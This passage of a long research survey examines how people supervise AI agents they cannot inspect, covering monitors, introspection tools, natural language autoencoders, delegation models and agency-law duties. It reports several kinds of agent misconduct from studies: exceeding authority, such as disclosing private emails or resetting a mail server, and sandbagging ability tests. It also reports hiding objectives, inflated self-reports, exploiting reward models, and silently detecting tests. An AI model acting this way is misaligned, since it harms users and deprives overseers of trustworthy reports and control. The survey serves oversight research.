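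The first steps of this argument have better support than the later ones. Dissanayake and colleagues saw people rely on tests passing, and many of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had grown less careful. But Mitchell and colleagues base the claim that skill itself decays on research into other uses of AI and on developers' own accounts. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this does not show that people who supervise agents get worse at catching mistakes. The argument's feedback loop through training is a prediction.

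Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as a plan unfolds. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They checked about as often as before but chose better what to check. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the set-up.

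Anthropic's usage data suggest a more hopeful possibility, that experienced users monitor less often but better. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, where people stop approving every step and intervene when something goes wrong.

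Users who turn off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions would therefore rise even if users paid no more attention than before. The 17% of interruptions that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much also had little to do with oversight. The data also don't show whether users interrupted in time, which Summer Yue could not do from her phone.

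*SWE-chat* gives a further reason not to judge supervision by how often people object. Users who left all the coding to the agent pushed back after about 46% of prompts, roughly as often as users who shared the work with it. But the code the agent wrote alone introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code that people wrote alone. The projects may also have differed in other ways that affected these rates.

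The evidence that knowledge of the subject helps is stronger. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and had Claude rate how well each user understood the task. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts, compared with five for novices. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of the novices'. This fits the idea that experts supervise less often but better. However, "verified" could mean that the tests passed, so code with many of the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues planted might have counted as a success. Claude also treated correcting the agent as a sign of expertise, which builds part of the result into the measure.

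The coding experiment avoids both problems, because the researchers knew where the defects were. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact percentages mean little, but the pattern suggests that people supervise well because they know the work rather than because they are used to delegating it.

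If so, experienced users can for now monitor less often and still do it well, using knowledge that many of them gained by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge's concern applies more to people who start out with agents and never get that practice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether supervisors catch them. A company that did this with the same staff for a year or two could find out whether their skill was fading. No study of AI agents has yet measured such a decline directly.

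## What can users and developers check when they cannot see intentions?

Most of the programmers who missed a silent defect had checked the agent's code, but not the part that contained the defect. Software can help by listing the choices an agent made and linking each one to evidence. Users can also ask the agent about itself. Developers can train it to answer more honestly, or try to read its activations. The methods that examine an agent's aims most directly are the hardest to validate.

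### Showing the choices an agent made

An agent that builds a web page has to make many choices its user didn't specify. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a browser extension that lists some of these choices while the agent is still working. A second model reads the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning, and the code or images produced so far. When it finds a choice that the user's prompt left open, it displays a short "decision card" with a link to the evidence. If the agent is building a potluck planner, for instance, a card might show the formula it chose for the number of dishes. Sidecar also suggests ideas to explore. It can't change the agent's work, and nothing goes to the agent unless the user sends it.

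Sixteen people at a large technology company each did one task with Sidecar and one without, either making videos or building small web tools. Waits for the agent typically lasted a little over a minute. Participants spent 35% of that time away from the agent's tab without Sidecar and 13% with it. With Sidecar, they also felt more involved and said they considered more alternatives. Six of them discovered an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One participant saw what kind of game the agent was building and stepped in. In the task without Sidecar, that participant had understood what the agent was doing only when the interface appeared.

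This took more effort, and the median rating for mental demand doubled from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, partly because people had to relate each card to the agent's work. The cards could also cover decisions the user didn't care about. One designer had deliberately left the choice of algorithm to the agent and wanted to know instead where it got the spacing and the font.

Pu and colleagues did not measure how many important choices Sidecar missed or whether the finished work was better. Many participants said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, so a choice that never appeared on a card might have become even easier to overlook.

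Users may also need to know how much an agent's choice affects the result. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, give the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps and the price, has it buy the tickets, and then has to pay a surcharge on arrival. The agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state. Every step was correct for residents, so checking the steps could not reveal the problem unless the teacher thought to ask about residency. A path map would show the price for non-residents next to the price the agent found.

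The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, tested this idea on data analysis, where reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. They took two questions, such as whether having children affects how often people have affairs, and nine defensible analyses of each. The 48 participants stated their beliefs, saw some results, and stated their beliefs again. For one question they saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other they saw three analyses or all nine. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards an extreme result:

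W = (final belief − initial belief)/(displayed result − initial belief).

Someone who starts at 10, sees a result of 30 and ends at 25 has moved three quarters of the way to the result, so their W is 0.75. Showing people several analyses lowered W by 0.28 on average, and their final beliefs were closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent about 138 seconds longer on the review and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses seemed to add little over showing three, though the study was too small to be sure.

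People rarely thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific statistical model or a specific variable to adjust for. This is good evidence that a user who sees one answer will tend to accept the choices behind it. But experts had designed the nine analyses, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can identify important alternatives to its own analysis. The single result was also deliberately extreme, so the benefit would presumably be smaller if the agent had chosen a typical analysis.

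An agent can avoid interrupting the user by showing alternatives after it acts, but that is too late for a purchase or a deletion. In those cases, the agent needs to show the alternatives first. This fits the finding that agents that consulted their users overstepped less often.

### Tracing a choice to its evidence

An agent working on a long task leaves far more evidence than anyone will read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created AgentMonBench, a three-part software engineering benchmark. It tests whether a monitor, here a language model that reviews an agent's work, can find the important choices and point to the evidence for each.

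| Test | What the monitor receives | What it must find | How the researchers know the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | A program and a specification with several conditions missing | Important behaviour that the specification leaves open | They removed the conditions |
| SilentSwap | A complete specification and a program with five altered behaviours | Where the program departs from the specification | They made the changes |
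| FeedbackTrace | A real coding session that stops before the user objects | The decision the user should verify | The user's later objection |

SilentSwap recreates the kind of fault that people missed in the coding experiment. In one example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct is altered to also accept answers with a similar meaning. The program still runs, but its scores no longer measure exact matches. Every altered program had to pass the existing tests and fail a new test written to detect the change. Human reviewers also checked the answers in all three parts and reached final agreement on 92–94% of them.

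Sun and colleagues organise the record into a graph to make the monitor's job easier. For a coding session, software first splits the record into units, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result, and notes where each came from. It then groups the units by activity, linking what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it replied. Finally, it groups related activities and connects the groups. The software follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model, so this stage can't invent evidence. The monitor reads the organised record, selects the choices the user should verify, and cites the original passages.

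The graph improved 67 of the 72 benchmark scores for eight models (nine scores per model). But on the real coding sessions, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures, even with the graph. The best scores on SilentSwap were between 0.61 and 0.73. A monitor like this can point users to choices worth checking, but it misses too many for a clean report to be reassuring.

FeedbackTrace also relies on users having noticed a problem and objected. Its answer key therefore omits the decisions they never noticed, which may be the ones they most need help with. SilentSwap partly makes up for this because its answers don't depend on users' complaints.

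Evidence of this kind establishes what the agent did and which requirement it affected, but not why.

### Asking the agent

The easiest check is to ask the model how it will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran 12 models through nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure and breaking an agent's rules. They then compared several ways of predicting in which situations each model would do these things more often.

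| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after it saw its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The same, after it saw the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after it saw the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after they saw the questions | 0.35 |
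| Other models' actual behaviour | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0 means the prediction doesn't help rank the situations, and 1 means it ranks and spaces them perfectly. The models seem able to predict roughly how AI assistants behave, but not much about how their own behaviour differs from that of other assistants. Frontier models did no better at describing themselves. The self-reports were also flattering. For harmful behaviours, models estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% for every subject when asked how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure.

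A user who wonders whether an agent might delete files without asking will learn at least as much by asking about the behavior of capable agents in general as by asking what this agent would do. The evidence comes from forecasts, though, and an agent may be better at explaining something it has just done. The agent tests were also especially hard to predict because the model saw only the start of each task.

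Other experiments have found that models have some self-knowledge. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses another, in which researchers trained GPT-4o to choose condos, refrigerators and other items according to random preferences. The model's reports of how much it weighted each feature correlated at about 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. The weights were random, so the model could not have guessed them from common sense. But training might have given it a stored description of its preferences, which it could repeat without observing how it makes a particular decision.

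### Training an agent to admit things

Developers can train a model to answer such questions more honestly. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about high-school facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when asked. They then gave it long, unrelated tasks, each with an objective it was told to keep secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors only on American Airlines, even though those flights were far more expensive.

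When the researchers asked about hidden objectives, the original model always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. Admitting mistakes about school subjects carried over to admitting a secret booking rule.

But the hidden objectives were written in the model's prompt, so the model only had to report what it could read there. An aim acquired in training isn't written in the model's context. The trained model also reported what the prompt told it to do whether or not it had succeeded, and it remained just as likely to carry out the objective, so a user who asked about the expensive flights would get an honest answer only after the agent had booked them.

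In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of one model, each to have a known habit, such as always choosing the cheapest home. They then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit. If the adapter learns the general skill of reporting habits, it should also work on a copy with a habit it was not trained to report.

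One test of the adapter used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and extra training to deny them. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

The adapter was less successful at finding the aim behind a set of behaviours. One test model had 52 odd habits because it had been trained to exploit errors in a reward model, a program that grades answers during training. The test model reported 16 of these habits with the adapter and two without it. But the adapter's reports never stated that the model was aiming to get high grades from the reward model. The adapter also produced false alarms. For two models that deliberately performed below their ability, 33% of its reports described such behaviour, but so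 did 15.8% of its reports on models that did not deliberately underperform.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer needs another way to tell a model's true report about itself from a plausible invention. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that misaligned models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour, depending on their training data. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found a possible internal sign of accuracy. In models that described their preferences faithfully, the computation behind the description was more similar to the computation behind the choice. The experiment covered only a narrow decision task, but the comparison doesn't require understanding what the report means.

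### Probes and natural language autoencoders

The alternative to relying on a model's answers is to read its activations. The simplest tool is a linear probe. To find out whether a booking agent represents a room as reserved, researchers would collect activations from many bookings and label each one "reserved" or "not reserved". If h is the list of numbers in an activation, the probe might estimate the probability that the room is reserved as

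p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w·h + b))),

where w and b are numbers adjusted to fit the labels. The researchers would then test the probe on bookings it had not seen.

A probe is too simple to add much that isn't already in the activation. But it detects only what researchers chose in advance to look for, and if their labels come from the confirmation screen, it has the problem that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes.

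Probes can also stop working when a model is trained further. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that probes on small experimental models became almost useless after 1,500 more training steps. The information was still in the activations, but its form had changed. A correction fitted to activations from before and after the training made the probes work again in all nine cases. A developer who updates a model therefore has to recalibrate its probes.

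Natural language autoencoders don't require a question in advance. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They work as follows:

1. Researchers take an activation h from the model they want to study, at one layer and one token.
2. A modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of it.
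3. Another modified copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces ĥ, an estimate of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to make the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible.

The researchers score the reconstruction by

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²)/(average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The versions for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Nothing in this training goal requires the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for moving too far from that style.

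In one case, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and relied on that answer. A separate method that traces how internal features influence one another supported this account. A hidden belief like this could explain to a user why an agent ignored a tool.

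The descriptions also suggested that Claude sometimes suspected it was in a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

The researchers looked for a hidden aim in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had the same kind of training to exploit a reward model. An AI investigator using the autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. The autoencoder didn't significantly increase the number of habits the investigator found, whereas the introspection adapter revealed many habits but not the motive. The two tools may therefore be useful together, though these experiments used different underlying models.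 Even with the autoencoder, the investigator missed the motive at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim.

### Checking a translation nobody can look up

A false description can still get a high reconstruction score. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the flight is cheap" whenever the activation represents a full flight, and the reconstructor learns that those words mean a full flight. The reconstructor could then recover the activation accurately from a description that misleads readers. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does.

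Dingeto found such private codes in all five standard training runs on small artificial tasks. He also audited a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time. Only about 2% of the claims detectably affected the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter, but it suggests that the score mostly reflects the general subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of private codes in their own autoencoders for Claude. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the scores. But many specific claims about the text were false, so the researchers read the descriptions for themes and put more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

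One check that doesn't rely on the reconstruction score is to change the activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme, the description mentioned a rabbit. Researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time. This shows that the description captured something that influences the output, though an edit about a mouse might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

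To study whether models believe they are being tested, the researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, which tended to reduce the signs of suspicion. They also shifted the model's activations towards or away from suspicion, and the measure moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld fairly object to calling this a belief about being tested, because the activation might represent only that the prompt looks artificial. A developer would still want to know that a model distinguishes tests from real use, because its behaviour in tests might then be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

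A third approach is to test with questions whose answers are known. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge when a book was written, or what a writer's native language was. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. The descriptions contained information that the model had but did not report when asked. Further training of the autoencoder sometimes made such results worse even as its reconstruction of the activations improved, so a developer can't use the reconstruction score to decide when an autoencoder is ready for an audit.

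They also tested whether the descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They cite related work in which autoencoders and several other activation-reading tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. A user who wants to know whether the agent would have booked the direct flight if the label had been clearer is still better off changing the label and rerunning the task.

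### What users can do and what only developers can do

| Method | What it requires | Can a customer of a hosted agent use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision cards | The agent's visible work and a second model | Yes, if the product offers them |
| Alternative paths | Extra runs, or a list of options before the agent acts | Yes, for tasks that are cheap to repeat |
| Evidence-linked record | Full logs or files and a second model | Yes, if the provider supplies the logs |
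| Asking the agent | A question | Yes, but the answer is weak evidence |
| Training for honest reports | Permission to train the model | Only where the provider sells this service |
| Introspection adapter | The model's parameters and many specially trained copies | No |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | No |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and a large amount of computing | No |

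Some users can do what developers do. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface for outside developers, and a business could do the same with any model whose provider allows it. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines can access its activations and apply every method in the table.

Training and running an autoencoder also takes a lot of computation. For one open model, Gemma-3-27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. A long agent task can easily exceed that length, so even a developer has to choose which moments to examine.

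Anthropic has released training code, trained autoencoders and a public demonstration for several open models. It used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, and customers can read what it published about those audits. But a customer whose Claude agent books the wrong flight can't run an autoencoder on that booking.

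## When is it reasonable to delegate to an agent one cannot inspect?

People often delegate to someone whose aims differ from their own. A client may resent a financial adviser's fees but still hire the adviser because the investments do better even after the fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. It argues that a user can reasonably delegate to an agent whose aims don't exactly match their own if they have good reason to expect a better result than from doing the job alone, after allowing for uncertainty about what the agent knows and wants.

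### A model of the decision

The model's three ingredients are how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the user's, and its reach, meaning the options it has that the user lacks. The user doesn't know which of several possible states the world is in, and gives each one a probability, π. The agent's beliefs and values can differ from state to state, so the user's uncertainty about the state includes uncertainty about the agent.

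For a set of available acts A, let B(A) be the act the agent would choose, and let u be the value of the result to the user. The user should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if

E_π[u(B(A))] ≥ E_π[u(a)]

for every set A and every act a in it. In other words, the user must expect the agent's choice to be at least as good as any act the user could pick now, whatever the decision turns out to be.

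This condition is very demanding. If the agent shares the user's values, the condition holds only if the user trusts its judgement completely, so that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least t, the user expects at least t too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the agent's values may differ from the user's, the user must also agree with the agent's preferences between acts after learning its beliefs and values. The evidence on current agents does not justify that much trust.

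One kind of job requires much less. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it closed and get nothing. On her own, she always opens it and averages 2. Before Bob decides for her, he learns one of the two amounts that are not in the box. If he shared Alice's values, he would leave the box closed when only −5 and 3 remained possible, and she would average 2.33.

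But Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, and she can't tell which. He now opens some boxes he should leave closed and leaves closed some he should open. Alice's average falls to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If his bias were always less than 1 in either direction, it would never change his choice, and she should delegate to him.

To compare the two over many decisions, Herrmann and colleagues give each decision-maker a score,

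S = L − G,

where the loss L counts the bad offers it accepts and the good ones it refuses, and the gain G counts the good offers it accepts. Delegation is reasonable if the agent's score is no higher than the user's. Each score uses the offers that the decision-maker would actually face, which is how reach comes in. In another example, Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice but can open five kinds of box, while she can open only three. She averages 0.67 a box and he averages 1.9. He could keep 1 for himself each time and still leave her better off.

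Giving an agent more access can also increase the harm it does. For example, an agent that can use a bank account to pay a bill on time can also empty the account.

The model assumes that both parties have consistent preferences and always maximise expected value, which real agents don't do. Herrmann and colleagues offer it as a benchmark. It is most useful for showing which quantities a user should try to estimate.

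### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose a task is worth 40 to a user who does it personally. An agent that succeeds delivers 100, and one that fails causes a loss of 1,000. If the probability of failure is q, delegating is worth

100(1 − q) − 1,000q = 100 − 1,100q.

This equals 40 when q is about 5.5%, so the user should delegate if q is lower. If a check that costs 5 reduces 80% of the losses to zero, delegating is worth 95 − 300q, and the break-even probability rises to about 18%.

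| Arrangement | Loss if the agent fails | Break-even probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| Check that catches 40% of losses | 1,000 | 7.9% |
| Check that catches 80% of losses | 1,000 | 18.3% |
| Wider authority, no check | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| Wider authority, check that catches 80% | 10,000 | 2.6% |

The second row is closer to the coding experiment, in which people fixed about 40% of the silent defects. Users can usually change an agent's permissions even though they can't change its aims. The last two rows show what happens if they give it wider authority, such as access to the company's main account, so that the loss from a failure is ten times as large. At a failure rate of 2%, delegating without a check is worth 78 with the narrower authority and −102 with the wider one. To be equally good, the wider authority would have to raise the value of success from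 100 to about 284.

Users rarely know q, and opacity makes it harder to estimate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the agent fails 1% of the time and a 10% chance that it has a hidden aim that makes it fail half the time. The average failure rate is 5.9%, so without a check the user should do the task personally, even though the agent is probably reliable. If the user could find out which kind of agent it was, the expected value would rise from 40 to about 84, so opacity lowers the expected value by about 44 in this example.

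The check recovers most of that, raising the value of delegating to about 77, although the user still knows nothing about the agent's aims. But this assumes the check catches losses from a hidden aim as often as honest mistakes. If it catches 80% of the losses from the reliable agent and none from the other, the value falls to about 37, and the user should again do the task personally. An agent that can evade the check is therefore a much bigger problem than one whose aims are merely hard to see.

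Users also cannot simply take q from a benchmark such as AuthorizationBench, which measures oversteps under temptation rather than losses in ordinary work. But a user who delegates the same job repeatedly can learn q from experience. Herrmann and colleagues model this as trying both options and moving towards the one that gives better results, but note that it helps less as the stakes rise. A user needs about 54 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5.5% of the time. To be as confident that it fails less than 0.6% of the time, the user needs about 500, and any failure along the way would mean a loss of 10,000. Even a perfect record is informative only if the agent behaves the same way when it has more authority.

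### Setting limits for unknown aims and abilities

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules for dealing with people who have private information. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends it to AI agents whose aims and abilities are both unknown. The paper starts from the premise that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that knows how to break into a server can fail a hacking test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a model that doesn't know how can't pass. An agent's claims about its aims can't be checked this way, because a badly aligned agent can give the same answers as a well-aligned one.

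Suppose an agent has to spend money on a user's behalf. The right amount, θ, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, in thousands of euros. The agent knows θ but prefers to spend θ + b, where b is its bias. The user doesn't know θ and loses (a − θ)² if the agent spends a. The user can only set a cap on spending.

If the user knows the agent's bias b, the amount by which it overspends, the best cap is 1 − b. The cap takes effect only when the agent wants to exceed it, so the best cap equals the average of the right amounts in those cases. The best cap is 0.9 for an agent that overspends by 0.1 and 0.7 for one that overspends by 0.3.

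Suppose a company tests each agent's ability first and sets its spending cap according to the result. If more capable agents are less biased, they get higher caps. No agent gains by hiding its ability, and the company does as well as if it could see the bias directly. If more capable agents are more biased, the company would like to give them lower caps, but a capable agent could then fail the test on purpose to get the higher cap, so the company can do no better than to give every agent the same cap. With biases of 0.1 and 0.3 equally likely, and both agents able to spend up to their caps, that common cap is about 0.78.

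How useful ability tests are for setting permissions therefore depends on whether more capable agents are better aligned, and the evidence on that is mixed. The problem can arise even if no agent understands the tests. Bergemann and colleagues point out that when developers retrain or remove models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models may be those that misbehave only where oversight is weak.

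The same framework can compare an agent that is well aligned on average with one whose aims are well understood. Bergemann and colleagues use "interpretability" to mean how sure the user is of the agent's bias. If the bias has average b̄ and variance σ², an agent with unlimited authority costs the user b̄² + σ² on average. The best cap is

1 − √(b̄² + σ²),

as long as no possible bias is larger than the cap. No menu of options that asks the agent to report its own bias can do better than this single cap.

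Suppose one agent always overspends by 0.3, while another overspends by either 0.06 or 0.42, with equal probability. The second has a lower average bias, 0.24, but is less predictable. With unlimited authority, either agent would leave the user with a loss of 0.09. The best spending cap is also the same for both, 0.7. Under that cap, the loss is 0.054 with the predictable agent and 0.047 with the unpredictable one. The unpredictable agent is then the better choice because the cap limits the damage if its bias is large and rarely restricts it if its bias is small.

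Alignment and interpretability are thus substitutes in choosing the cap, since more of one can make up for less of the other. But they are complements in value, because improving one makes improving the other worth more. If σ is 0.1, for example, a small reduction in variance is worth about eight times as much when the average bias is 0.1 as when it is 0.3. The user gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, and so gains more from being sure about it.

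GPT-6 Astra, which exceeds its authority less than its predecessor but is harder to read, may be a trade-off of this kind. Based on the delegation model, users can probably accept it more easily if they can limit what the agent does. But this works only if the limits cover whatever might go wrong, and a spending cap doesn't stop an agent from leaking a customer list. The delegation model also assumes that users know how likely each bias is, which is harder to estimate for an agent that is harder to read.

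### Which tasks to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues describe two features of a task that affect these calculations. Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result. A computer can check a formal proof, but checking open-ended research takes an expert's time. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. A user can discard a draft email but can't take back one that the agent has sent. In the worked example, verifiability raises the share of losses that a check catches, and reversibility reduces the size of each loss.

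| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Fixing a bug in a separate copy of the code, with thorough tests: delegate, then check the result | Buying a specified ticket: let the agent prepare the purchase, and check it before payment |
| Hard to verify | Summarising research for a report: delegate, but treat the result as a draft | Deleting records that look unnecessary: keep the decision, or limit how much the agent can delete |

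Being able to undo a failure helps only if someone notices it in time. In the example without a check, the break-even probability is 40% if the user can undo any failure at a cost of 50. If half the failures go unnoticed until it is too late and cost the full 1,000, the break-even probability falls to 9.6%. A faulty research summary, for example, is much harder to withdraw after a board has acted on it than on the day the agent writes it.

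Users can often move a task to a safer part of the table by separating out the step that is hard to undo. The agent that arranges the Lisbon trip can compare flights and fill in the booking form, then stop before it pays. Many of its choices are easy to reverse until then. If the agent needs private information, some of the risk comes earlier. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which depend on a lot of sensitive context expose more of it. Once a stranger has seen a medical record, the user cannot undo the disclosure.

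Some tasks are also a matter of taste. A user can quickly check whether a logo has the right dimensions but may not know what would make it good until they have seen several versions. For such tasks, the user has to take part throughout, which makes the agent less useful but gives it fewer chances to go far in the wrong direction.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that for critical tasks, monitoring an AI agent may cost so much that using a human is cheaper. In the worked example, a check that cost 60 would cancel out the whole advantage of delegating, even if the agent never failed.

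### Human intentions are hidden too

People already hand money to travel agents whose intentions they cannot inspect. The law often judges people by whether they acted as a reasonable person would have, rather than by their intentions. According to Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin want the law to treat AI systems similarly, as "risky agents without intentions" judged by objective standards.

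Delegating doesn't require knowing what an agent believes or wants, but an AI agent doesn't necessarily warrant as much authority as a person with the same record. A human travel agent who cheats a client risks a lawsuit and the loss of other clients, while an AI agent has nothing of its own to lose.

A person's past conduct is also a better guide to what they will do next than an agent's is. Someone who has booked trips competently for ten years is unlikely to cancel a client's return flight to save money. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) cites a test of 14 leading agents whose accuracy had improved over 18 months, but whose reliability had not improved as much. The agents often failed on one run at a task they had completed on another. An agent can also fall for a trick it spotted in an earlier session, because it may not remember that session. And text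 on a web page can redirect it in ways that would fool few people.

In other respects, an AI agent is easier to supervise than a person. Its harness can log its actions and block any payment over 400 euros, and a user with the right access can rerun its decisions. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software engineering can address several worries about agents, arguably more strongly than the law controls people. This is most convincing for actions that a program can recognise, such as a payment, and less so for a choice between two permitted flights, where the user depends on the agent's judgement.

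AI agents are therefore easier to restrict than people but harder to deter, so it makes sense to rely less on trust and more on limits and checks.

### The duties of a human agent

A travel agent also has legal duties. In the United States, these fall under agency law, the common law that applies when one person agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. Agents who break their duties may have to compensate the client and give up any profit they made. Cheong and colleagues examine four of these duties and argue that current AI agents can't fulfil any of them.

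| Duty | What it requires of a travel agent | Why it is hard to apply to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the client alone, with no secret commission | The provider's interests can shape its training and its hidden instructions |
| Disclosure | Tell the client what they would want to know, such as that a fare is non-refundable | It cannot reliably report its reasons, its memory or the likely cost of a task |
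| Care | Be as competent and diligent as a reasonable travel agent | No profession has established what a reasonable AI agent would do |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given, follow lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones | It may mistake somebody else's instruction for the client's |

Cheong and colleagues support this with examples of agents failing. One agent disclosed 124 emails containing private information, including bank details and medical records, after someone other than its owner said the request was urgent. Another reset an entire mail server to delete one email. A third told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory, although they were still in its context. As for cost, the number of tokens an agent uses on the same coding task can vary by a factor of 30 from one run to another.

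Developers may be able to make many of these failures rarer. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra suggests that training can at least make agents more obedient. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may soon be out of date. Their argument about loyalty is less likely to become outdated, because it concerns who controls the agent, and a more capable agent can have equally divided loyalties.

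*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives an example of divided loyalty. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed, and the model may have worked exactly as its provider intended. This differs from the price steering towards wealthier users, which needed no deal with a seller.

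Providers could easily build agents that behave this way. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment with 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. Models also concealed the sponsorship and promoted payday loans when instructed to. Amazon could gain from such steering by its shopping agent. Genasci Smith, Wu and King note in *Designing Loyalty* (2026) that Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether advertising relationships affect its recommendations. This doesn't show that the agent favours Amazon, but shoppers have no good way to find out whether it does.

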